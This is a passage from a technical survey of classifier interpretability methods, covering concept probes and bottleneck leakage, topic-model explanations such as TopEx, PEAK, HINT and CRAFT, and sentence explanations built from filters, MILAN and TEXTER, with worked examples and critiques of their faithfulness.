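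The second probes did have indirect help, since the researchers chose their examples using a probe trained on horses. Some of those examples might have been cows, which share real features with horses. A further test gives stronger evidence. When the researchers put the same objects on random backgrounds, the accuracy of ordinary probes fell from 0.83 to 0.55. The unnatural pictures may explain some of that drop, but much of it probably occurred because the probes relied on pasture, roads and sky.

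Training a probe with outlines of the object, and making it ignore position, gave the best accuracy on random backgrounds (0.61) but only 0.73 on normal pictures. Outlines are also no use for a concept such as "blurred". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also suggest training on difficult counterexamples, such as empty pastures for a horse probe, and recommend checking visually which parts of a picture a probe responds to. The choice of layer matters too, since in several late layers the "dog" direction had no clear effect on the scores for dog breeds.

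Imperfect probes can still be informative. In the main layer studied, moving along the "dog" direction raised the scores of dog breeds about 70 percent of the time, while for most other classes the figure was near 50 percent. All the types of probe compared gave similar results. So the direction was related to dogs, but a TCAV score can't show how much of the effect came from dogs and how much from the things that usually surround them.

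### Leakage in concept bottlenecks

A bottleneck should pass on only its named concepts, but its scores can carry other information. In an extreme case from *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s. A second network then used the two scores to decide whether each digit was odd or even. Because the true answer for both concepts was always "no", the second network's accuracy should have been no better than 50 percent, but it was 69 percent.

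The explanation is that the scores were probabilities, not yes-or-no answers. A 9 looks a little like a 4 and might get 0.03 for "is a 4", while a 0 might get 0.001. Both mean "no", but the second network can use the difference to work out which digit it is looking at. Researchers call this leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

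where y is the class, c the yes-or-no concepts, ĉ the probabilities and H the remaining uncertainty. The formula gives the amount that the probabilities reveal about the class beyond what the plain answers reveal. In the digit example, the plain answers leave one full bit of uncertainty about odd or even, and an accuracy of 69 percent implies that at least 0.11 bits leaked.

Leakage may account for much of the success of bottlenecks on the bird photographs. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on the attributes that people had marked in each photograph. The best classifier identified 37.5 percent of the birds, whereas published bottlenecks exceed 70 percent. The usual training labels make leakage easy because they give every bird of a species the same attributes, even when a leg or wing is out of sight.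 A model can therefore recognise the species from any cue and predict the attributes labelled for that species. When the researchers limited each concept score to evidence from a small patch of the image, the accuracy attainable from the scores fell from 72 percent to 43 percent.

They also blurred the body part that a concept refers to. In a concept embedding model, a type of bottleneck that represents each concept with several numbers, the blurring lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1 but changed the predicted species in 19 percent of cases. Someone reading the concept scores would have seen almost no reason for the change.

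Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge that 37.5 percent isn't a strict ceiling. Each photograph's labels came from one online worker and are sometimes wrong, and a yes-or-no label omits details that a network can legitimately use, such as how curved a beak is. But these problems with the labels don't explain the blurring result.

Making every concept a yes or no reduces leakage, but *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that such models start with far lower accuracy. Some leakage can also remain, since Mahinpei and colleagues found that enough yes-or-no concepts can reveal a lot about an image even if they are meaningless. Other methods penalise class information in the concept scores during training, as in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026). *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found strong leakage in a label-free bottleneck and none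 in its own design, which models how concepts depend on one another. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shows that concept scores can be unfaithful even without leakage.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that some leakage is necessary, because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. He trained a strict bottleneck on 22 bird attributes, and a hybrid that also had 500 numbers not tied to any named attribute. The hybrid was right 73 percent of the time and the strict model 48 percent, though they predicted the attributes about equally well. The two models also relied on much the same attributes. On average, 4.3 of the five attributes with the largest weights for each species were the same in both, almost as many as between two training runs of the strict model. The hybrid's training penalized errors that remained after all 22 attributes had been corrected,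 and without this penalty only 2.0 of the five matched.

This is a good defence of leaky models as classifiers, but a weaker defence of their explanations. Contrary to what Espinosa Zarlenga argues, a strict bottleneck can fully explain its predictions even with an incomplete list of concepts, because it computes those predictions from the named concepts alone. With such a list, though, it doesn't predict the species very well. The hybrid's explanation leaves out whatever the 500 unnamed numbers contributed.

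Leakage can also cause corrections to make predictions worse. If a model wrongly scores a thick beak as thin, its unnamed numbers may have learned to compensate. A birdwatcher who corrects the beak score then removes only one of two errors that had cancelled out, and the prediction gets worse. Espinosa Zarlenga had proposed that leakage would be benign if the extra numbers held all the missing information and each concept's own information stayed in its own score. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, proved that a model can come as close as you like to meeting both conditions and still do arbitrarily badly after a correction. Espinosa Zarlenga's training penalty helped when users corrected every concept, but not reliably when they corrected only a few, which is more realistic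 for a model with hundreds. Adding a second penalty for any single correction that makes predictions worse substantially reduced the harm without reducing accuracy.

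## Explanations in terms of topics

Concept methods need a person or a language model to supply the concepts. A topic model instead finds groups of words in a collection of texts, and people usually name the groups afterwards. Researchers have used topics to explain classifiers by adding up word scores within each topic, looking for topics that correlate with predictions, building classifiers that base their predictions on topics, and applying the mathematics of topic models to a network's activations.

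### How a topic model works

The best-known topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan published in 2003. It is a simplified story about how documents arise. Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, set it out as follows:

1. Draw the document's mixture of topics, such as half food and half service. The Dirichlet distribution in the method's name supplies these mixtures.
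2. Draw the document's length.
3. For each word, draw a topic from the mixture, then draw a word from that topic.

Each topic gives a probability to every word in the vocabulary. Suppose there are only four words and two topics:

| Word | Probability in "food" | Probability in "service" | P(food given the word) |
|---|---|---|---|
| tasty | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| burgers | 0.45 | 0 | 1 |
| rude | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.2 |
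| waiter | 0 | 0.55 | 0 |

In a half-and-half review, the expected share of "tasty" is 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.25. The other three words have expected shares of 0.225, 0.25 and 0.275, so this mixture could easily produce "tasty burgers, rude waiter". The last column shows the probability that a word came from the food topic, if both topics are equally common overall. For "tasty", it is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9.

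Nobody writes reviews this way, and the story ignores word order, but it is useful because software can use it to infer topics from existing documents. Given only the documents, without class labels, the software searches for topics and mixtures that would make their words probable. Each topic it returns is an unnamed list of weighted words.

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) gets a similar result through algebra. It starts with a table X that has a row for each document and a column for each word, and looks for two smaller tables, W and H, that contain no negative numbers and minimise

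‖X − WH‖²

Each row of W gives the amount of each topic in one document, and each row of H gives the weight of each word in one topic. LDA's expected word shares are also a product of this kind, with the mixture (0.5, 0.5) as the row of W. But NMF's weights aren't probabilities, so they don't have to add up to 1. Language-anchored decomposition, the concept method, is similar to NMF but takes one table from CLIP, while NMF learns both.

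### Adding up word scores by topic

Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2023), in *TopEx*, wanted to compare language models trained for the same task. Word scores are a poor basis for this because a model's vocabulary can have tens of thousands of entries. TopEx starts with the words' Shapley values and divides each one among the topics. For a single input, the score of topic t is

Lₜ = Σ_w P(t | w) × φ_w

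where φ_w is the Shapley value of word w. With the probabilities above, the burger review gives:

| Word | Shapley value | Part for food | Part for service |
|---|---|---|---|
| tasty | 3 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| rude | −1.5 | −0.3 | −1.2 |
| waiter | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Total | 1 | 2.4 | −1.4 |

The explanation is now "food +2.4, service −1.4". The topic scores still sum to the review's score of 1, because each word's Shapley value is divided among the topics.

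Now consider a second review classifier:

s′ = (8/3)·tasty − (5/3)·waiter

The second classifier ignores rudeness and penalises any mention of a waiter. Like the first, it gives the burger review a score of 1. Its Shapley values are 8/3 for "tasty", 0 for "rude" and −5/3 for "waiter", so food scores 0.9 × 8/3 = 2.4 and service scores 0.1 × 8/3 − 5/3 = −1.4. These are exactly the first classifier's topic scores. The second classifier would penalise "tasty burgers, charming waiter" just as much, but most people would take "service −1.4" to mean that it penalises bad service. One could tell the two classifiers apart by deleting "rude" from the review.

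This happens because TopEx compresses three word scores into two topic scores, and infinitely many sets of word scores give the same result. With 30 topics and thousands of words, there are far more ways for different word scores to produce the same topic scores. So if two classifiers get different topic scores for the same review, their word scores must differ, but their word scores may also differ when the topic scores are the same.

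For whole datasets, Havaldar and colleagues mainly use a version without signs. It averages the absolute value of each word's score over all occurrences of the word, then divides the average among the topics. In this version the burger review would get 3 for food and 2 for service, which doesn't show that the service counted against the restaurant.

Havaldar and colleagues applied this version to two language models, DistilRoBERTa and GPT-2, after training both to predict the star ratings of Yelp reviews. They fitted 30 LDA topics to the reviews and scaled each model's topic scores to sum to 1. For five-star ratings, the share for "dining" was 1.2 percentage points higher in DistilRoBERTa than in GPT-2, and the share for "negativity" was 1.2 points higher in GPT-2. They suggest that GPT-2 may identify bad reviews by their negative words, while DistilRoBERTa has learned to recognise descriptions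 of a five-star meal. That is possible, but the differences are small, and the researchers don't report how much the scores vary when the same model is trained again.

A second comparison gave a clearer result. DistilRoBERTa and GPT-2 were both 99.1 percent accurate at detecting fear in short online comments, but words for negative emotions had 16 percent of the total importance in DistilRoBERTa and only 7 percent in GPT-2. The word groups here came from LIWC, a ready-made dictionary of word categories.

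### Correlating topics with predictions

*Predicting In-game Actions from Interviews of NBA Players* (Oved, Feder and Reichart, 2019) relates topics to a network's predictions without using word scores. Its networks take a basketball player's pre-game interview as input and predict whether he will exceed his own recent average on seven measures, including fouls and points. The data were 1,337 interviews with 36 players. The best text-only network predicted fouls correctly 57.5 percent of the time, compared with 50.4 percent for always guessing the more common outcome.

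They fitted 36 LDA topics to the training interviews. Then, for each measure, they scored every topic on the test interviews:

score of topic z = Σᵢ ŷᵢ θᵢ_z

Here θᵢ_z is the share of topic z in interview i, and ŷᵢ is +1 if the network predicted "above average" and −1 otherwise. They associate the highest-scoring topic with a positive prediction. For fouls, that topic's top words included "aggressive", "defensively" and "guard"; for points, "fun", "star" and "enjoy". The topics for two measures of shooting distance had no obvious connection with shooting distance. On six of the seven measures, the network's average confidence in a positive prediction rose steadily with the share of the highest-scoring topic.

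This is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because some topic always has the highest score. The formula also uses totals instead of averages, which favours common topics when the predictions are unbalanced. Suppose the network makes 60 positive and 40 negative predictions. A topic that fills 30 percent of every interview scores 18 − 12 = 6, although it doesn't distinguish the two groups. A topic that fills 10 percent of the positive interviews and 2 percent of the negative ones scores lower, at 6 − 0.8 = 5.2. This may be why one of the topics for shooting distance consists of everyday words such as "game", "last" and "night".

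Averages would fix that problem, but a correlation still wouldn't show what the network used. Players might talk about defence mostly before games against certain opponents, and the network might respond to the opponents' names. The topic would then correctly describe the interviews that got positive predictions, but not the reason for the predictions.

The method makes it easy to compare networks. LDA finds topics without using the networks' predictions, so Oved and colleagues could apply the same 36 topics to two networks. The topics correlated more strongly with the predictions of a network based on BERT, a pretrained language model, than with those of an older design, which was less accurate on every measure when predicting whole games.

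### Classifiers built on topics

Topics certainly affect a classifier's decisions if it computes them from topics alone. In *PEAK*, Ayci, Özgür and colleagues (2023) built such a classifier to help people decide whether a photograph is too private to share. A commercial image tagger gave 20 tags to each of 32,000 photographs. NMF grouped the tags into 20 topics, such as "nature", whose top tags were "tree", "park" and "wood". A random forest, which combines many decision trees and isn't a neural network, then predicted "private" or "public" from the topics. It classified about 88 percent of 5,000 test photographs correctly.

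PEAK explains each prediction with a fixed sentence pattern, which it chooses from the topics' Shapley values:

- If one topic has at least 70 percent of the total contribution, ignoring signs, the sentence names only that topic.
- If topics on both sides have at least 20 percent each, the sentence names both sides, for example that a picture relates to "child", which signals private, but also to "design", and is therefore public.
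- If the topics on one side add up to at least 80 percent, the sentence names the top three.
- In all other cases, PEAK calls the explanation weak and names the largest contributors.

In a study with 45 participants, the average ratings for detail, satisfaction and understanding were between 3.6 and 3.9 out of 5. These ratings measure plausibility. The sentences can also omit the absence of a topic, which sometimes has a large effect on the prediction. Ayci and colleagues consider such effects difficult for users to understand and possibly unnecessary to show. The topics also don't explain the tagger's output, so if the tagger wrongly detects a child, the explanation will repeat the mistake.

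Baia and Cavallaro, in *Image-guided topic modeling for interpretable privacy classification*, try to reduce the effect of wrong tags by using the images themselves to find topics:

1. Represent each image by a list of numbers from ImageBind, a model that places images and text in the same space, and group similar images.
2. Have a vision-language model describe each image, extract keywords, and keep those that an object detector can find in the image.
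3. Fit a topic model to the keywords within each group.
4. For each group, keep the ten topic words that best match its average image. These words form the group's descriptor.
5. Score every image by its similarity to each descriptor, and train a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the scores.

The fourth step catches some errors that the second misses. In one group of 69 images, 12 had the tag "cup" although none of the 12 showed a cup. The match with the average image removed "cup" from the descriptor.

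Baia and Cavallaro tested the method on PrivacyAlert, where it found 31 groups, and on VISPR, where it found 47. The figures are percentages of correct predictions:

| Classifier | PrivacyAlert | VISPR |
|---|---|---|
| PEAK, with Baia and Cavallaro's tags | 81.2 | 83.5 |
| image-guided topics | 86.9 | 87.6 |
| less interpretable classifier on the ImageBind numbers | 89.1 | 91.8 |

Using the topics lowers accuracy by 2 to 4 points, but each descriptor's contribution to a decision is then just its similarity score times its weight.

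The "children" descriptor in PrivacyAlert also shows that a description of the data can differ from a description of the classifier. People labelled only 28 percent of the photographs in the "children" group as private, but the weight that the classifier uses in its calculation treats "children" as evidence for "private". Explaining the classifier by the 28 percent would therefore get the direction wrong. Only about 25 percent of all the photographs were private, however, so the conflict is milder than it looks. The weight may also depend on other descriptors that match the same pictures.

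*Hierarchical Interpretation of Neural Text Classification* (Yan, He and Gui, 2022) presents HINT, a text classifier that uses topics less directly. HINT represents each sentence by a context vector, which carries information about the class, and by a list of topic shares. It mixes the context vectors so that sentences on similar topics influence each other more, then averages the results and predicts the class. Its explanations give the topic and sentiment of each sentence, for example that a film review is negative about the acting but positive about the soundtrack.

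HINT computes the mixing weights from the overlap between sentences' topic shares. Suppose three sentences have shares of (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9). The overlap of the first with the second is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, and with the third it is 0.18. HINT raises e to the power of each overlap and scales the results to sum to 1. In the first sentence's new vector, the first sentence then gets 41 percent of the weight, the second 38 percent and the third 22 percent. Overlaps lie between 0 and 1, so no sentence can get more than about 2.7 times the weight of another.

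HINT correctly classified 89.1 percent of film reviews, 98.4 percent of patients' reviews and 95.4 percent of news articles, slightly better than a BERT classifier on all three. But when Yan and colleagues removed the mixing step, accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points on each set of reviews and 0.5 on news. This suggests that the topics in the explanation mostly describe the text and contribute little to the prediction.

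Other results are more favourable. Deleting the 60 words that HINT ranked highest, including topic words such as "screenwriter", lowered accuracy on film reviews by 4.6 points. The drop was 2.3 points for VMASK, a method that selects individual words. The measure is noisy, though, because deleting only 40 words had produced a larger drop for VMASK, of 2.8 points. Three raters gave HINT's explanations 4.28 out of 5 for faithfulness and VMASK's 4.06, but such ratings mostly measure plausibility.

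### Topics in a network's activations

NMF works on any table without negative numbers, such as the activations of a layer that ends with ReLU. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, use this to look for recurring patterns inside an image classifier:

1. Collect the images that the network assigns to a class, including its mistakes, and cut them into crops.
2. Record each crop's activations in a late layer, which gives a table A with one row per crop.
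3. Find the non-negative tables U and W that minimise ½‖A − UWᵀ‖². Each column of W is a pattern of activations, and each row of U gives the amount of each pattern in one crop.
4. Look at the crops that contain the most of a pattern, and name what they have in common.
5. Multiply the amounts by random numbers between 0 and 1, run the rebuilt activations through the rest of the network, and measure how much the class score varies because of each pattern.

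The crops correspond to documents, the neurons to words and the patterns to topics. Fel and colleagues call the patterns concepts but, unlike in TCAV, nobody has to supply them in advance.

The fifth step uses a measure called the total Sobol index:

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all amounts except i)] / Var(Y)

This is the share of the variation in the class score Y that would remain, on average, if every amount except that of pattern i were fixed. Suppose the "chain saw" score is 3 × blade + 1 × engine, and an image contains one unit of each. Varying the two amounts independently produces variances in the ratio 9 to 1, so the blade gets 0.9 and the engine 0.1. A pattern that lowered the score would get the same index as one that raised it by the same amount, so this index doesn't show the sign either. But this step tests whether the network's output depends on the pattern, which a correlation between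 topics and predictions can't do.

In one example, a network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel". CRAFT found two main patterns, which Fel and colleagues interpret as dirt and ski trousers. Both are common in pictures of people shovelling, and the network had probably never seen an astronaut's trousers.

Fel and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people predict a classifier's decisions on new images. Participants first studied examples with the classifier's decisions and one type of explanation. The figures are the average percentages of correct predictions over three sessions:

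| Task | No explanation | Best heatmap | CRAFT without heatmaps | Full CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| husky or wolf | 62 | 82 | 85 | 94 |
| types of leaf | 75 | 85 | 85 | 86 |
| red fox or kit fox | 60 | 60 | 53 | 52 |

CRAFT was much better than heatmaps on the first task, about as good on the second and worse on the third, where no method was clearly better than no explanation. The full version of CRAFT includes a heatmap for each pattern, and much of its advantage on the first task came from combining the patterns with the heatmaps.

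The patterns looked fairly coherent to people. Fel and colleagues showed participants five crops, one of them from a different pattern. Machine-learning experts found the odd one out 70 percent of the time and other people 61 percent, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Splitting a pattern into finer ones by applying NMF to an earlier layer raised these figures to 75 and 67 percent, although the improvement for experts was not statistically significant.

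Sparse autoencoders perform a similar decomposition with thousands of patterns, only a few of which are active for any one input. Researchers often use them to study language models. Girrbach and Akata argue that they are topic models, and support this by adapting LDA's account of how a document is generated. In their version, a document is made up of many small arrows instead of words. Each arrow has a topic drawn from the document's mixture, a direction drawn close to that topic's own, and a length. The sum of the arrows, plus some noise, is the list of numbers D that represents the document.

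To run this story in reverse, the method must find the topic strengths a that are most probable given D. Girrbach and Akata assume that the arrows are very numerous and very short, that all the arrows of a topic point the same way, and that the total strengths of different topics are independent. With suitable settings, the most probable strengths are then the ones that minimise

‖D − Wa‖² / 2σ² + β Σₖ aₖ, with every aₖ ≥ 0

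where W contains the topics' directions, σ is the size of the noise and β sets how unlikely large strengths are. This is a standard training objective for sparse autoencoders. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction of D, and the second keeps the total strength low.

They also made ordinary topics from a sparse autoencoder by estimating which words go with each pattern and merging similar patterns. To test the topics, a language model was given five words from one topic and one from another, and tried to pick out the one that didn't belong. With 50 topics, it succeeded 54 percent of the time on five text collections, compared with 45 percent for topics from the best of eight other models and 17 percent for guessing. On three image collections, the lead was only 0.3 points.

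These tests measure how well the method describes datasets, not how well it explains a classifier. Girrbach and Akata conclude that the patterns are themes that combine to form an input's representation, not separate mechanisms that researchers can adjust one at a time. If so, finding a "dog" pattern in a classifier's activations would show that the theme is present, but not that the class score depends on it. The derivation doesn't prove this view, because a training objective can fit a topic model even if real activations arise in some other way. Girrbach and Akata also acknowledge that a pattern's strength doesn't always match the topic's importance.

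Another option is to train a network to represent topics from the start. Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Semantic Information*, did this for a network that captions short videos. They fitted 100 LDA topics to human-written captions, and penalised the network during training if its activations didn't predict which topics occurred in a video's captions. To label the neurons, they found the neuron whose removal most reduced the prediction of each topic in a video.

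When Dong and colleagues reused the activations to classify videos by action, such as diving or cycling, accuracy was 91.1 percent, compared with 88.5 percent without the penalty. The labels also let users correct mistakes. For 20 videos with poor captions, they supplied a missing topic such as "dance", boosted the matching neurons and adjusted the network using the first half of the video. The captions for the second half improved in 17 of the 20 videos.

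### Choosing and naming topics

Topics make explanations much shorter, but using fewer topics loses more detail. With only one topic, the explanation of the burger review would be its total score of 1, which is the same for both review classifiers. If every word had its own topic, the explanation would be the original list of word scores, which differs between the two classifiers.

Researchers usually choose the number of topics by how coherent the topics are, a criterion unrelated to the classifier. Ayci and colleagues chose 20 topics over 10 because the tags within a topic were more alike (average similarity 0.20 against 0.18) and the topics overlapped less (0.43 against 0.48). These two measures may not be on the same scale, but if they are, tags from different topics were more alike than tags from the same topic.

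The choice can affect accuracy as well as the explanation. Baia and Cavallaro trained their classifier 30 times with different random starting points. When each topic had to cover at least 10 images, accuracy averaged 86.4 percent with or without the grouping of similar images. When the minimum was 30 images, accuracy averaged 86.0 percent with the grouping and 81.7 percent without it, and it varied much more from run to run without the grouping.

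Naming the topics also requires judgement. Havaldar and colleagues named theirs from the top 15 to 20 words, and report that all of them had a theme and were easy to name, but one of the topics from a collection of blogs is called "xbubzx". Even a sensible name can hide what a topic contains. In the burger review, "service" includes +0.3 from "tasty", which most people would not guess.

CRAFT's patterns belong to a single network, so comparing two networks requires first working out which patterns correspond. Topics from a shared collection of texts avoid this problem because they are the same for every classifier. However, classifiers that rely on different words may then look alike, as the two review classifiers do. A simple remedy is to show the word that contributes most to each topic score. The first classifier's explanation would then read "service −1.4, mainly 'rude'" and the second's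 "service −1.4, mainly 'waiter'".

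## Explanations written as sentences

A program could turn a topic score such as "service −1.4, mainly 'rude'" into a sentence without adding information. Explaining a neural network in sentences is usually harder because its activations have no names, so a person or program must first describe them in words. Those words may come from a source that has little to do with the classifier.

### Justifications and reports

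A sentence explaining a classifier's output can be a *justification*, which gives evidence in the input that fits the label, or a *report*, which states what the classifier used. "Favourable, because the food was good" is a justification. Anyone who had read the burger review and knew the label could write it without seeing the classifier. "Favourable, because the word 'tasty' occurs" is a report, and its author has to look at the formula or run the classifier on altered reviews to know that it is true.

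One way to tell a justification from a report is to swap the classifier for another that gives the same label for a different reason. Suppose a new classifier gives a score of 1 to every review that contains "burgers" and 0 to all others. Both classifiers give the burger review a score of 1. The same justification fits both, but a report has to cite "burgers" instead of "tasty" for the new classifier.

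A justification is useful to a birdwatcher who wants to tell two species apart, because it gives the features that distinguish them, even if the classifier relies on different ones. It may also include the classifier's actual reason by chance. But if a classifier calls a husky a wolf because of the snow, a justification will list the dog's wolf-like features, which hides the fault from a developer looking for it.

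### Captions conditioned on the label

*Generating Visual Explanations* (Lisa Anne Hendricks and colleagues, 2016) introduced an early system for explaining image classifiers in sentences. Its text generator received the predicted class and image features, and learned to write from human descriptions. Guo, Anderson and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Interpretation via Fine-Grained Textual Summarization*, describe the system as essentially image captioning with more emphasis on what distinguishes the class, and point out that its sentences depend only implicitly on the classifier's feature maps.

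The people who wrote the descriptions used to train the generator had never seen the classifier. Suppose the classifier recognises a seabird by the water behind it. If the descriptions mention beaks and feathers, the generator will learn to mention them too. The image features it receives may well include the water, but nothing in its training rewards mentioning it. Its sentences therefore justify the label rather than explain how the classifier chose it, even when they begin "This is an albatross because".

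Another approach is to train the classifier itself to predict both a class and a rationale. Wojciechowski, Lango and Dušek (2024) argue in *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification* that these rationales play no part in the decision, because the network predicts them independently of the class, and that such training often makes the classifier less accurate.

### Sentences built from filters

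Guo and colleagues built their sentences from the classifier's own calculation. They trained a convolutional network to recognise the bird species in CUB, the dataset also used for concept bottlenecks. The network's last convolutional layer contains filters, the pattern detectors that Grad-CAM uses. After that layer, the network only averages each filter's feature map and takes a weighted sum of the averages. A filter's average activation times its weight for a class is therefore exactly what the filter adds to the class score, but the filters still have to be named.

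The names come from captions. Each photograph in CUB has five, and the researchers extracted 9,649 different phrases from them, each made up of an adjective and a noun, such as "red eye". They score phrase t for filter f as

p(t | f) ∝ p(t) × Σ p(f | x)

where the sum covers the training photographs x whose captions contain t, p(f | x) is the filter's scaled activation for x, and p(t) favours rarer phrases because they carry more information. A phrase therefore goes with a filter if the photographs it describes activate the filter strongly. To explain why the network assigned photograph x to class c, they combine the filters:

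p(t | x, c) = Σ_f p(t | f) × p(f | x, c)

Here p(f | x, c) is the filter's share of the class score. The top five phrases then fill a template that names the class and continues "because it has". For one photograph of an Eared Grebe, the phrases included "long neck" and "red eye". Guo and colleagues prefer a template because using a second network to write the text would add uncertainty.

Suppose filter A responds equally to blue heads and black heads, so "blue head" and "black head" each get 0.5. Filter B gets 0.8 for "blue head" and 0.2 for "short beak". If A supplies a quarter of the class score and B three quarters, then "blue head" gets 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.725, "short beak" gets 0.15 and "black head" gets 0.125. Filter B therefore breaks the tie between the two head colors. Guo and colleagues say that, conversely, "black head" becomes more likely if B is inactive, but their formula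 doesn't seem to support that, since an inactive filter adds nothing and the two phrases remain tied at 0.5.

These sentences would change if the classifier had different filters or weights, so they are much closer to reports than the captions are. Their weak point is how the filters are named, because when a photograph activates a filter, every phrase in the photograph's captions gets equal credit. The researchers rely on thousands of photographs to separate the right phrase from the rest, which fails if two features always occur together. The captions also describe birds, and the researchers cropped the photographs to the bird. If a classifier of uncropped photographs relied on water, these phrases could not express that.

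Guo and colleagues tested the names by using them to find body parts. For a phrase such as "red eye", they combined the feature maps of the matching filters and checked whether the brightest point was near the eye. The point was within 30 percent of the bird's size from the correct body part in 60.9 percent of cases, compared with 47.5 percent when every phrase used the same mixture of filters and 28.3 percent for random points. The names therefore carry some information, though not very much. They also compared the sentences with human captions and found a slightly better match when the classifier was right (0.415 on a scale from 0 to 1) than when it was wrong (0.381). That test measures how well a sentence describes the bird, which is a doubtful goal for an explanation of a mistake.

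The method is most useful when the network's label differs from the dataset's. The network classified a blurry Seaside Sparrow as a Blue Grosbeak, and the explanation mentioned a "blue head". Someone justifying the label would hesitate to write that about a sparrow, but the researchers learned from it that the poor image quality had activated the wrong filters. In another case, the network classified a bird as a Yellow Warbler because of its yellow crown and head, while the dataset label was Yellow-bellied Flycatcher. A bird expert agreed with the network's label. About 4 percent of the labels in CUB are wrong.

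### A pipeline from neurons to text

Wojciechowski and colleagues work with the 1,000 everyday classes of ImageNet instead of birds, and let a language model write the final text. For each prediction, their pipeline does the following:

1. Use layer-wise relevance propagation to find the ten neurons that contributed most to the class score. A neuron here means a convolutional filter.
2. Describe each neuron with MILAN, a program that collects the training images that activate the neuron most and writes a short phrase about what they have in common.
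3. Divide the image into a 3 × 3 grid and record the cells where each neuron's activation exceeds half its maximum.
4. Give GPT-4 the class, the phrases and the positions, and ask for a readable summary.

The explanation for a picture of a lakeside is that the model detected water in the lower half, volcanoes and mountains in the upper half, walkways at the bottom and "items with straight features" at the left. The picture need not contain a volcano, because MILAN's phrase for a neuron describes the images that activate it most strongly, not the picture being explained. The mention of volcanoes means only that a neuron that responds strongly to pictures of volcanoes was also active for this one, perhaps because of an ordinary hill.

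The researchers compared the pipeline with an image-captioning program and with NLX-GPT, a system that answers questions about images and explains its answers. Ten people, half of them experts in explainable AI, rated the texts from 1 to 5. In three further tests, annotators read an explanation and tried to change or preserve the classifier's decision. In one test they covered the parts of the image that the explanation mentioned, and in another they covered everything else. In the third they used a list of MILAN's descriptions to choose up to five neurons to switch off.

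| Measure | Captioning | NLX-GPT | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| fluency | 4.17 | 3.46 | 4.17 |
| ease of understanding | 4.32 | 3.65 | 3.71 |
| how convincing | 2.08 | 2.25 | 3.07 |
| decision changed, mentioned parts covered | 50% | 60% | 88% |
| decision changed, everything else covered (lower is better) | 80% | 84% | 66% |
| decision changed, neurons switched off | 20% | 19% | 66% |

The last row is the most striking, but part of the gap comes from the test's design. The pipeline's text summarizes MILAN's phrases, so its readers could match it to the list almost word for word, while readers of a caption had to guess. The test also can't show that the phrases are correct. If MILAN had swapped the names "water" and "volcano" throughout, both the text and the list would contain the swap, and readers would still choose the same neurons. The result does show that the pipeline's text preserves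 the information about which neurons mattered. The covering tests depend more on the meaning of the words, although the pipeline's texts are longer and also give positions, which may have led annotators to cover more of the picture.

In a separate check, non-experts compared GPT-4's texts with the records it had received. They found unsupported claims in 8 percent of the texts and omissions in 44 percent, and judged 58 percent correct overall. The omissions were partly deliberate, because GPT-4 had instructions to summarize. Even if the records described the neurons perfectly, the texts would often leave something out. Wojciechowski and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations are not completely faithful, since both the relevance scores and MILAN's phrases are sometimes wrong. Researchers can score such phrases separately by checking how well they predict a neuron's activations.

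### TEXTER

Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, also start from influential neurons, but they turn them into a picture before looking for words. They were responding to an earlier method, Text-To-Concept, which converts a classifier's activations for a whole image into the format of CLIP, the model that rates how well phrases match pictures. For a photograph that the classifier labelled "cat", Text-To-Concept produced "cushions". Yamauchi and colleagues think this happens because it describes everything the classifier represents, whether or not the decision depends on it. Their method, TEXTER, has five steps:

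1. Use integrated gradients, with neurons in place of pixels, to find the six neurons that contribute most to the class score.
2. Create an artificial "concept image" that activates those six neurons as strongly as possible while keeping some statistics of natural photographs.
3. Run the concept image through the classifier, and convert its activations to CLIP's format with a linear formula fitted on a fifth of the ImageNet training pictures.
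4. Collect 130 candidate phrases. GPT-3.5 writes 100 from the class name, and a vision-language model writes 30 from the class name and the photograph.
5. Choose the three phrases closest to the converted activations.

For the cat, TEXTER gives "whisker spots".

The researchers used 1,000 photographs to check whether the classifier assigned concept images to the same class as the original photographs. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, did so 92 percent of the time, but a vision transformer did so only 11 percent of the time. When the researchers first broke the activations into simpler patterns with a sparse autoencoder, the transformer's figure rose to 99 percent, but the figure for a version of ResNet-50 trained differently fell from 79 to 48 percent.

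The high figures show that the selected neurons are enough to produce the class, but not that the concept image depicts what was in the photograph. A neuron might respond to both whiskers and pine needles, and an artificial image that activates it could contain whiskers even if pine needles activated it in the photograph. ResNet-50 was about 1.2 times as confident about the concept images as about the originals, which is to be expected because the concept images were designed to activate its "cat" neurons.

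Yamauchi and colleagues also compared TEXTER's phrases with Text-To-Concept's on 100 pictures. The main measure was CLIP's rating of how well the phrases match the image. For ResNet-50, TEXTER scored 0.227, Text-To-Concept 0.207 and random phrases from the list 0.205. But the images were TEXTER's own concept images, and TEXTER picks the phrases closest to the concept image in CLIP's format. This gave it a large advantage on the test, whether or not the concept image reflected the classifier's decision.

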